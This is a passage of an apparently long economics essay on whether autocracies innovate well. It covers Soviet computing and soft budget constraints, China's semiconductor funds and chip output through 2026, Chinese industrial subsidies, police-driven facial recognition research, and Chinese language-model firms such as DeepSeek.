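Peters, in *How not to network a nation*, blames bureaucratic obstacles and institutional stalemate for the failure of OGAS. This resembles the political replacement effect, in which rulers block technology that could cost them power, except that here the ministries blocked it and the rulers let them. A dictatorship can evidently be too divided to impose a technology that would strengthen central control. But it is far from clear that OGAS would have worked. Faster data would not have given factory managers a reason to report honestly, so the project might have collected false figures at great expense.

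### When a state cannot close its failures

The economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu proposed a general explanation for this uneven record. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that centralised economies did badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace because they could not credibly threaten to close failing projects. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out the model in steps:

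1. Before a project starts, nobody knows whether it will be cheap or expensive to finish. The funder can ask experts and committees to screen it, which costs time and money.
2. The funder pays for research. The innovator then learns whether the project is cheap or expensive, but the funder does not.
3. The funder pays for development. A cheap project is now complete, but an expensive one has produced nothing.
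4. The funder decides whether to pay again to finish the expensive project.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that research costs 10, development costs 30, expensive projects need another 40 to finish, and a finished project earns 60 on average. A cheap project then costs 40 and makes a profit of 20, while an expensive one costs 80 and loses 20. But by the last step the funder has already spent 40 on the expensive project and cannot get it back, so a state that controls all the money will spend another 40 to earn 60. Innovators know this and have no reason to give up after the research stage. The result is a soft budget constraint, even though each rescue is sensible when the decision is made.

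A rescue is harder to arrange with several independent investors. A new investor knows less about the project than the original one, and having to split the returns gives the original investor less reason to supervise it properly. An innovator who expects no rescue gives up after the research stage, when the loss is only 10.

A state in this position relies on screening projects in advance. How much profit this loses depends on how well experts can predict each project's outcome. The table shows the total profit from ten proposals, five cheap and five expensive. It leaves out the cost and delay of screening.

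| Share of proposals that experts judge correctly | State funder | Independent investors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 80 | 85 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 |

At 60%, the state approves three cheap projects and two expensive ones and earns 3 × 20 − 2 × 20 = 20. The investors earn more, 5 × 20 − 5 × 10 = 50, by funding all ten without screening and stopping the expensive ones early. If the state funded all ten, it would earn nothing, because it can't stop any of them.

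Maskin and Xu apply this to the Soviet record. Scientists understood the physics of aerospace from the outset, so committees could choose projects fairly well. The science behind computers was still at an early stage when work on the first ones began, so committees were likely to choose badly. In their model, the handicap is also larger where research is cheap compared with development, because investors then lose very little on each failed attempt.

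Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, add that a centralised economy will try fewer approaches at once, especially when each is small and likely to fail. If each approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, trying ten independent approaches instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If each has a 90% chance, the other nine can add at most ten percentage points. The gain also depends on the approaches being independent, because ten teams that share the same mistaken assumption will fail together.

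Trying many approaches is affordable only if most of them stop early. With the costs in the earlier example, ten projects, two of them cheap, would cost 160 if the other eight stopped after research, but 720 if the state finished all ten.

The switch to IBM's design fits this model well, because officials replaced several uncertain Soviet designs with a machine they already knew worked. Other parts of the record fit less well. The Soviet state did sometimes close projects despite the money already spent, as it did in 1939 with its research into steam-powered aircraft. OGAS never got far enough to need rescuing, and Zelenograd's main problem seems to have been too little money for factories.

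Some evidence from outside the Soviet Union supports the model. Guo studied the drug industry and found that companies with more research alliances also produced more new kinds of drug, though successful companies may simply attract more partners.

### Money, embargoes and secrecy

Low priority explains the failure of Soviet civilian computing better than poverty alone. The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, but the country built its bomb while still recovering from the war. Economic historian Mark Harrison writes that the defence industry under Stalin was always close to the global forefront, and it had first claim on people and materials. Civilian computing did not have this priority, so comparing the bomb with computers cannot show whether computing failed because it was unpredictable or because the government cared less about it.

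The effects of priority and predictability are easier to tell apart in projects that had only one of them. The hydrogen bomb was a top priority with a very uncertain design, and the Soviet Union succeeded by trying two approaches. The Soviet moon landing program relied on well-understood physics but got less money and attention than the American one, and it failed. Both cases suggest that priority mattered more than Qian and Xu's model allows, although two cases are too few to settle the question.

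Western export restrictions probably did serious damage to Soviet chip-making. Seventeen countries coordinated controls on advanced technology, including measuring equipment, materials and precision machines. Malashevich and Malashevich say that Zelenograd had to make almost everything itself, and that it could not copy even stolen samples exactly because Soviet materials and equipment were different. The United States also tried to keep uranium from the bomb project by buying up the world's supply, but the project needed only that one scarce mineral and eventually found it, while a chip factory needs hundreds of specialised inputs. But the restrictions do not explain why ministries blocked OGAS.

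Soviet military secrecy kept useful knowledge from civilian industry. Zelenograd was a defence-industry town until 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley*. The military's networks did little for the rest of the economy. The American military also kept secrets, and together with the space programme it bought most of the early American chips. But the companies that made those chips could also sell them to private customers and had good reason to look for some, while no such company could exist in the Soviet Union.

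### Directed projects in a democracy

The Manhattan Project, like the Soviet bomb project, tried several approaches at once. The Americans separated uranium in different ways, made plutonium in reactors and worked on more than one bomb design. When the Los Alamos laboratory found in July 1944 that its gun-type plutonium bomb would not work, it dropped the design within weeks and moved its staff to one that used explosives to compress the plutonium.

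A government that is the only funder can still close a failing project, even during a war. Maskin and Xu describe models that help explain this, in which a funder with a good alternative has less reason to rescue a bad project. Los Alamos had such an alternative, as well as a deadline.

The Apollo programme is an even closer comparison, because both countries were trying to reach the moon. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, Congress paid about $25 billion for it, and American astronauts landed in July 1969. A democracy had directed a large part of its industry towards a technical goal and beaten a dictatorship to it. The Soviet successes of 1949 and 1957 are therefore good evidence of what state direction can do when the goal is clear, but not of an advantage peculiar to autocracy.

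The Soviet failure in computing is equally weak evidence against autocracy in general. Qian and Xu's model is about how many independent sources of money an economy has, and an autocracy can have many. Taiwan was still under martial law in February 1987 when its government and private investors founded TSMC, which became the world's leading contract chipmaker. Maskin and Xu also report Qian and Xu's argument that China had partly escaped the Soviet problem before its market reforms of the late 1970s. China's central government had handed control over much public money to local governments, which were often too poor to rescue loss-making firms.

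## China's state programme for semiconductors

In most recent years China has spent more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. Its leaders consider this dangerous, because foreign governments could cut off the supply, as they did to Soviet chipmakers. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for the industry. It called for mass production of 16- or 14-nanometre chips by 2020 and for the main parts of the industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030. (A figure in nanometres names a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, although it no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.)

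Under a broader industrial plan, Made in China 2025, China aimed to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Its largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, so the country met its technical target for 2020. However, the share of its chips that it made itself was less than half the 40% goal.

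The main source of money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.2 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Caixin (2024). The 2024 round is less than twice what one company, Taiwan's TSMC, spent on plant and equipment that year (about $30 billion).

The fund buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. Its third round has 19 shareholders, led by the Ministry of Finance with 17.4% and an arm of the China Development Bank with 10.5% (TechNode, 2024). Most of the first round's money went to factories, including those of SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong and the memory maker Yangtze Memory. Much less went to makers of chipmaking equipment, and this later mattered a great deal.

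China's system is looser than the Soviet one at Zelenograd, because SMIC sells shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and several levels of government compete to attract chip plants. But nearly all the large funders answer to the Communist Party, so a favoured company may still have a soft budget constraint, meaning that it expects to be rescued if it runs out of money.

Democracies also fund their chip industries. The United States set aside $39 billion for factory grants in 2022, and South Korea announced a $19 billion plan the day before China registered the third round of its fund.

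### A factory without chips and a fund without its managers

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, founded in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the first round of the Big Fund. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but they won the support of a district government in Wuhan and hired a former head of research at TSMC. They bought an ASML lithography machine and soon pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out in 2020, the district took over the company, and it closed in 2021 without starting production.

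The Big Fund did not own any of Hongxin, so the case is better evidence of what happens when local officials who cannot judge a technology compete to host it. It also shows that China can close a failed project, at least when the government behind it is too poor to continue. Local enthusiasm does not always lead to failure, since Yangtze Memory, in the same city, became a serious producer of flash memory.

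In July 2022 anti-corruption investigators announced cases against Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that had received money from the fund and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption. As Che wrote in the South China Morning Post, China created its largest chip fund despite this record. We cannot tell from the prosecutions how much of the money was lost, and many of the companies the fund supported now make chips in large volumes.

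### Output, yield and lithography in late 2026

SMIC's 7-nanometre chips first appeared in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone that used one. Many people in Washington were surprised, because export rules had kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China. These machines, sold only by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times. TSMC had already shown that 7-nanometre chips could be made without EUV when it produced its first ones in 2018.

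Repeated exposure slows chip production, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains that it also causes more defects. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the designer Cambricon fail to meet their specification. In test runs of TSMC's much more advanced 2-nanometre process, more than 60% of the chips were usable, although the two companies' chips may differ greatly in size.

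Size matters because one defect can ruin a whole chip. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With an invented D of 0.25, a piece of silicon of 6.65 cm² has a 19% chance of being good and one of 4 cm² has a 37% chance. Those are about the sizes of the processor pieces in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 AI chips, and Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shrank them for this reason.

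Estimates of how many advanced chips China can make differ widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put output in February at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Capacity probably would not exceed output by this much in a year of severe shortage, so at least one estimate is likely to be wrong.

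SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3% of its capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Most of its output is older kinds of chip, though, so these results are little evidence of how its 7-nanometre production is going.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how far apart the two are:

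| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined computing power, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre in the best process available | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and its best chip has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by linking many more chips into one system. These figures are for theoretical performance, and Epoch AI expects the gap in practice to be wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

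Even the 4% overstates what China can make by itself. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type that Chinese factories can supply, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

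ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia is growing too, so if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

China is further behind in lithography. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that state-owned Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* gives planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент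 ASML*, which also reports that some critical parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan.

China also has a prototype EUV machine, in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) relays a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for a working chip is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV but still using DUV, and gave no date.

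### What Chinese subsidies usually buy

We can't observe how China's chip industry would have developed over the past decade without the Big Fund, but economists have measured the effects of other Chinese subsidies. Shipbuilding is a useful comparison because the government named it a strategic industry in 2006 and provinces rushed to support it. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014. China does not publish these subsidies, so the researchers inferred their size from how shipyards' costs changed after the policy began. They then simulated the world industry with and without each type of support.

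China's shipbuilding subsidies were worth an estimated 624 billion yuan. Of this, 431 billion helped new shipyards to open, for example through cheap land. Another 156 billion supported production and 37 billion supported investment. China's share of the world market rose by more than 40%, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea, but each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards.

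Support for new shipyards was the most wasteful kind because it attracted small, inefficient firms. The government later limited support to a "White List" of approved shipyards, which raised the return even though the list favoured state-owned companies over the most efficient ones. Support for Hongxin looks like the same mistake as support for new shipyards, while the Big Fund's concentration on a few large chipmakers looks more like the White List.

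Profit is a narrow test, however. Barwick and colleagues also calculate that the extra ships made freight cheaper and increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year. They find some evidence that naval shipbuilding benefited too. A government that fears an embargo would also value a chip factory for more than its profits.

Subsidies across the wider economy do no better. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, examined companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, which have had to disclose direct subsidies since 2007. Disclosed subsidies rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. They estimated each company's total factor productivity (how much it sells given its workers, capital and materials), then checked whether productive companies received more money and whether the money made them more productive.

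Larger and more profitable companies received larger subsidies, but so did less productive ones, and productivity fell very slightly after a subsidy. Even subsidies labelled as support for research had no detectable effect on productivity. Employment rose in the year of the payment and tended to fall the year after, which suggests that some companies hired people to qualify for the subsidy. Managers and consultants described brokers who find subsidies for companies and take a percentage.

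Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and a struggling company might attract subsidies because it is already in decline. When they split the companies by type of owner, the link between low productivity and larger subsidies was statistically significant only for foreign-funded ones. This fits poorly with a simple explanation in which officials prop up failing state companies. The data also cover only direct payments, not share purchases, which are the Big Fund's main tool. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt Chinese subsidies in general, but it is weak evidence about the semiconductor programme.

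Fabrizio Zilibotti, one of the economists behind the distance-to-frontier theory, later co-wrote *From Imitation to Innovation* (König, Storesletten and colleagues, 2022), a study of where China's research money goes. The paper models each firm as improving either by copying a better firm or by doing its own research, and fits the model to Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it matters which firms do research. Suppose research succeeds 10% of the time, while a firm that tries to copy meets another firm at random and, if that firm is better, learns from it half the time. A firm that is better than only 20% of others has a 40% chance of improving by copying (0.8 × 0.5), so a subsidy that moves it into research cuts its chance of improving to 10%. A firm that is better than 90% of others has only a 5% chance of improving by copying,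 so it should do research.

In China, taxes, cheap credit and political favours distort firms' choice between research and copying. As a result, a firm's size is a better predictor than its productivity of whether it does research. König and colleagues find that halving the variance of these distortions would speed up growth. A moderate general subsidy for research would also help, but a very large one would slow growth by drawing firms into research when they should be copying. Some firms also relabel ordinary spending as research to collect the subsidy.

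They fitted the same model to Taiwan and found that research there was more productive. China would grow significantly faster with Taiwan's research productivity, even if it allocated its money just as badly. Bad allocation, which the study was designed to measure, is therefore only part of the problem.

### Why China is still behind

Poor allocation by the state, foreign export controls and the difficulty of the technology could each explain the remaining gap.

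The difficulty of making advanced chips held SMIC back before export controls did. TSMC began mass-producing 16-nanometre chips in 2015, and SMIC reached the equivalent about four years later, in 2019, when export controls had barely restricted its access to equipment. Other companies failed even with full access. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, could buy any machine that ASML sold, but it gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost.

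Export controls then widened the gap. SMIC was still about four years behind at 7 nanometres, the last generation that chipmakers could produce fairly economically without EUV. TSMC has since moved to 3 nanometres and beyond, while Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. Controls on memory similarly hold back Huawei. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that restrictions on equipment delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years.

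The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers. Customers that would have gone to TSMC now have to use SMIC, which is the main reason SMIC recovered from a slump in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Without the controls, Huawei could have its designs made in Taiwan and would probably sell much better AI chips, but SMIC would have fewer customers willing to accept its low yields. The controls limit China's supply of AI chips today but may strengthen its factories in the long run.

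Bad allocation explains the programme's cost better than it explains China's technology gap. The money that Hongxin wasted could not have bought an EUV machine, because nobody was allowed to sell China one. Putting so little of the first round of funding into equipment makers probably did more damage. That choice was reasonable in 2014, when Chinese factories could import what they needed, and private investors might well have made it too.

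China may also be using its finished chips inefficiently. RAND cites the poor allocation of AI chips among companies as an example of waste in China's AI policy, although it expects the policy as a whole to speed up Chinese AI. This waste matters more in a shortage, because better developers cannot get the chips that other companies leave idle. But even if perfect allocation doubled the useful work done by Huawei's 2026 chips, that would be equivalent to less than 8% of Nvidia's output.

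The gap is therefore weak evidence about authoritarian institutions. A democracy that started late and could not buy EUV machines would face most of the same problems.

### What patience bought

Before the controls, private investors had little reason to fund an advanced Chinese chip factory, since Chinese designers could hire TSMC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs 100 and earns 60 if TSMC stays available but 200 if an embargo cuts it off. An investor breaks even when the chance of an embargo is about 29%. If the government values having its own chips during an embargo at another 150, it breaks even at about 14%. Between those two probabilities, only the state would fund the factory.

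The Chinese government funded its chipmakers for about a decade. The memory maker CXMT lost money in 2022, 2023 and 2024, before demand from AI pushed up memory prices. SMIC used only 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023 and its profit fell by more than 60% that year, but it kept expanding and had the extra capacity ready when demand returned. Barwick and colleagues found that subsidising shipyards in bad years would have been almost twice as effective as doing so in booms, so supporting chipmakers through the downturn may have been unusually good timing. The funding produced a working 7-nanometre industry and a domestic supply of memory, and private money alone would probably not have built either. It is unclear how much of this was foresight, because American policy made the factories so valuable.

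Electric cars and batteries show what Chinese subsidies can do with more competition. National purchase subsidies ran from about 2009 to 2022 and went to cars that people chose to buy, so customers helped decide which companies survived. Scores of carmakers entered and many failed. Tesla opened a wholly owned factory in Shanghai in 2019, which put more pressure on local firms. BYD, a private company, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025, and CATL, also private, is the world's largest battery maker.

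The battery industry differed from the chip industry in other ways besides competition. For several years the government in effect reserved battery subsidies for cars with Chinese batteries, which protected CATL from its South Korean rivals. Foreign carmakers had a century of experience with petrol engines but much less of a lead in electric ones. No single foreign company made a machine that every battery factory needed, so no foreign government could stop the industry by blocking exports of one machine.

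## Facial recognition in China

Facial recognition software matches a face in a photograph or video to a known person. Chinese police buy a lot of it, and Chinese companies are among the best in the world at making it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of algorithms by accuracy, and argues that police demand is part of the reason. The study is the strongest evidence so far that autocracy and frontier innovation can reinforce each other.

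The working-paper version, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2021), gives two conditions for innovation and autocracy to reinforce each other. The technology must strengthen the ruler, and the ruler's demand for it must encourage innovation in uses that do not benefit him directly. The first condition reverses the political replacement effect, since it gives the ruler a reason to pay for new technology instead of blocking it. The second is harder to meet. Soviet military computer networks, for example, served the state but did little for the rest of the economy.

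### Records of unrest, contracts and software

Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

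Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, of which 1,095 had at least one public security contract. They could count each company's products because Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with the government. They trained a neural network to sort these products by intended customer, but its classifications were correct only about 72% of the time, so the division between commercial and government software is rather rough. A count also gives a minor product the same weight as a breakthrough, and the researchers accept that most of these products were small inventions.

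### Whether the technology strengthens the state

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next. About 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 more police contracts in the following quarter (0.20 standard deviations). The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so ordinary changes in unrest explain little of what police bought.

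A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the researchers used weather to isolate the effect of protests. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest also happens locally, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software months later. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median result from 100 different splits was 0.24, which is probably closer to the truth.

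Police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests they were using the software and had not bought it just for show.

The next test, whether the software reduces unrest, is more difficult because police buy it in places where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather made unrest more likely. They found roughly that

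effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

where S is a prefecture's past purchases of police facial recognition, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture, 0.69 in one with purchases one standard deviation higher and 0.46 in one with purchases two standard deviations higher. Where police had bought both software and cameras, the reduction was larger still. AI that schools, hospitals and other agencies had bought made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments buying more technology.

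This is the least certain part of the study. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and a local government that bought more software may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. In a quarter with average weather, prefectures with more and less of the software had almost the same amount of unrest, so the software seems to reduce surges of unrest without making a place calmer on average.

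The data could also miss protests that never reached the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also report similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for the regime's stability.

### What the companies made next

To test the second condition, Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They treated these contracts as politically motivated, although they could not observe the motive directly. Before the contract, these companies were not producing software unusually fast. Two years after it, they had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of these were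 for commercial customers such as shops.

The table shows how many extra products the companies made in those two years, depending on which companies the researchers compared them with.

| Comparison group | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Companies with no contract, with unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Companies whose first contract came from a non-police agency | 9.8 | 5.5 |
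| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |

The last row probably understates the effect, because a contract helps a company partly by bringing in money. When the researchers predicted unrest from the weather, the figures in that row were similar (4.1 and 1.6) and statistically significant. Still, much of the apparent advantage of a police contract over a hospital or bank contract may come from the size of the contract or the company.

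Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts. This difference is larger than the share of companies with politically motivated contracts that exported at all (1%) because the calculation gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries. Many of the export records came from a bibliography of governments buying surveillance technology, so they mainly show that other governments wanted the same products. The accuracy rankings are better evidence that the companies had reached the frontier.

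Contracts could help the winners while harming their rivals, for example by drawing away engineers. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this among companies that never won a contract. In prefectures with unrest, these companies made 24 more products over two years, more than twice the gain of the companies that won contracts. It is hard to believe that other companies' contracts caused this increase. Unrest may be more common in cities where software companies are growing anyway, which is a good reason to prefer the estimates that use the weather.

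Police contracts signed after quiet quarters also led companies to make more commercial software, though the increase was if anything slightly smaller than for contracts signed after unrest. The political motive therefore did no visible harm, but companies benefited without it too. They benefited from having a large customer, and democracies can also provide one, as the American military did for early chipmakers. Beraja and colleagues mention the technology that Israel's armed forces have supported. China's autocracy contributed an unusually large demand for one product. According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, China has more than half of the world's roughly one billion surveillance cameras.

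### Police footage as training data

A police contract can bring a company money, a better reputation and political connections, as well as video of millions of faces. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to isolate the effect of the video. An algorithm that learns to follow a suspect from one camera to another can also tell a shop which customers have come back. David Yang told Harvard Magazine that a company does not have to choose between police and commercial uses.

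Their model gives each kind of software its own equation:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

government software = G(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

Data and tools appear in both equations because a company can use the same data and tools in both products. Staff can work on only one product at a time, so a police contract also takes people away from commercial work. In the model, commercial output can therefore rise or fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company moves 20 of its 100 commercial software engineers to a police contract. Commercial output rises to 104% of its old level if the police data makes the other 80 engineers 30% more productive, but falls to 96% if it makes them only 20% more productive.

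Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had an above-median number of cameras per person, and "data-scarce" otherwise. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts made about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2%. They also made 2.9 more government products, so they did not give up commercial work to serve the police.

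However, the data seems to account for the smaller part of the gain. Commercial output rose by about 5.8 products after a data-scarce contract and 7.7 after a data-rich one. We cannot separate the effect of the data exactly, because data-scarce contracts also provide some data.

The researchers did not see what data companies received or how they used it. They inferred access from the number of cameras, and prefectures with more cameras may differ in other ways. But the result held when they controlled for local income and contract value, when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts from a company's home province. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company also said in 2019 that government data was the biggest source of data for companies like his. This evidence makes data a plausible but unproven channel.

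Bombardini (2021), an economist who discussed an early version of the paper, said the two studies were the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important spillovers on commercial AI. A democracy could get some of the same spillovers without more surveillance of its citizens, since governments also hold health records and satellite images. Yang suggests treating access to government data as public infrastructure, like roads, with basic privacy protections.

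Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman acknowledge that giving data only to chosen companies favors them over newcomers and could discourage entry. If Aghion and colleagues are right that entry matters most near the frontier, a policy that helped a young industry could slow it down later.

### The cost of repression elsewhere

Even if surveillance helps one industry, repression may slow innovation in others. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that authoritarian institutions hurt innovation in general. Like Knutsen, they blame restrictions on information, and add that state control makes it harder for scientists to choose their own research. Even without a ban, a firewall or a manipulated search engine can slow innovation by making information take longer to find.

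Karpa and colleagues also argued that surveillance can help deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They left open which effect would be larger. If the next advances came from new ideas, they expected the United States to stay ahead, but if larger datasets mattered most, China might take the lead. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* also pointed out that Chinese government agencies shared data with companies much less effectively outside facial recognition. The AI boom that followed did depend on huge datasets, but these were mostly public text, which can be collected without surveillance.

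*AI-tocracy* does not show whether repression helps a country overall, because it does not measure the harm repression does to the rest of the economy. Beraja and colleagues studied only facial recognition companies, so they could not tell whether growth there held back other kinds of AI or other fields. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that surveillance raises output by 20% in an industry that makes up 1% of the economy, while repression lowers output everywhere else by 0.3%. The country gains 0.2% of its economy and loses almost 0.3%, so it ends up slightly poorer.

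Cross-country studies of democracy and income suggest that the true loss could be much larger than that, although their estimates come mainly from poorer countries. People also suffer harms that output does not measure. In a VoxChina summary of their work, the researchers say that the state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI, but potentially at the expense of privacy.

### Why language models are different

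Language models meet both conditions less well than facial recognition does. They can help a ruler, for example by making censorship cheaper. But unlike face-matching algorithms, they can also generate criticism of him, which Chinese companies have to work to prevent. Police demand is also less likely to improve language models for other uses. Training on camera footage does very little to help a model write software or prove theorems. A government's archive of banned posts could help a company build a better censorship filter, but the market for such filters is much smaller than the market for a general assistant.

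Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in 2026 that China's supposed data advantage does not carry over to the later stages of training. She thinks the advantage is small even in pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns from a large body of text. Chinese and American companies train largely on the same public internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat that block outside companies from collecting it, and Chinese companies have little reason to exchange data with each other.

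After pre-training, companies refine a model with more specialised data, a stage called post-training. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. Raw surveillance records are of little use in post-training, and the Chinese industry that supplies specialised data is at a much earlier stage than the American one.

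These estimates show where companies use their chips, which is not quite the same as how much they gain from each kind of data. Qian also notes that Chinese language models are months behind American ones. This lag fits her argument, but China's shortage of advanced chips could explain it equally well.

Tencent owns WeChat and trains its own language models, so it may be able to use WeChat text that is closed to its rivals. That advantage comes from owning a popular app rather than from state surveillance, and Meta has a similar one through Facebook and Instagram.

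## DeepSeek and the other Chinese language-model companies

Police demand helped build China's facial recognition industry, but DeepSeek, the country's best-known language-model company, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades shares by algorithm. High-Flyer owns DeepSeek and gave it what ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) calls "no-strings-attached" money. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research before the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he began hiring language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular late that year, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*.

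No state plan called for such a company. In 2017 and 2018 the science ministry picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime to lead national AI platforms. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time and cost much less to use.

DeepSeek alone would be weak evidence about China, because having a rich founder willing to spend trading profits on research is partly luck. But Moonshot AI, which depends on outside investors, released a strong model, Kimi K2, that July. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, soon released strong models too.

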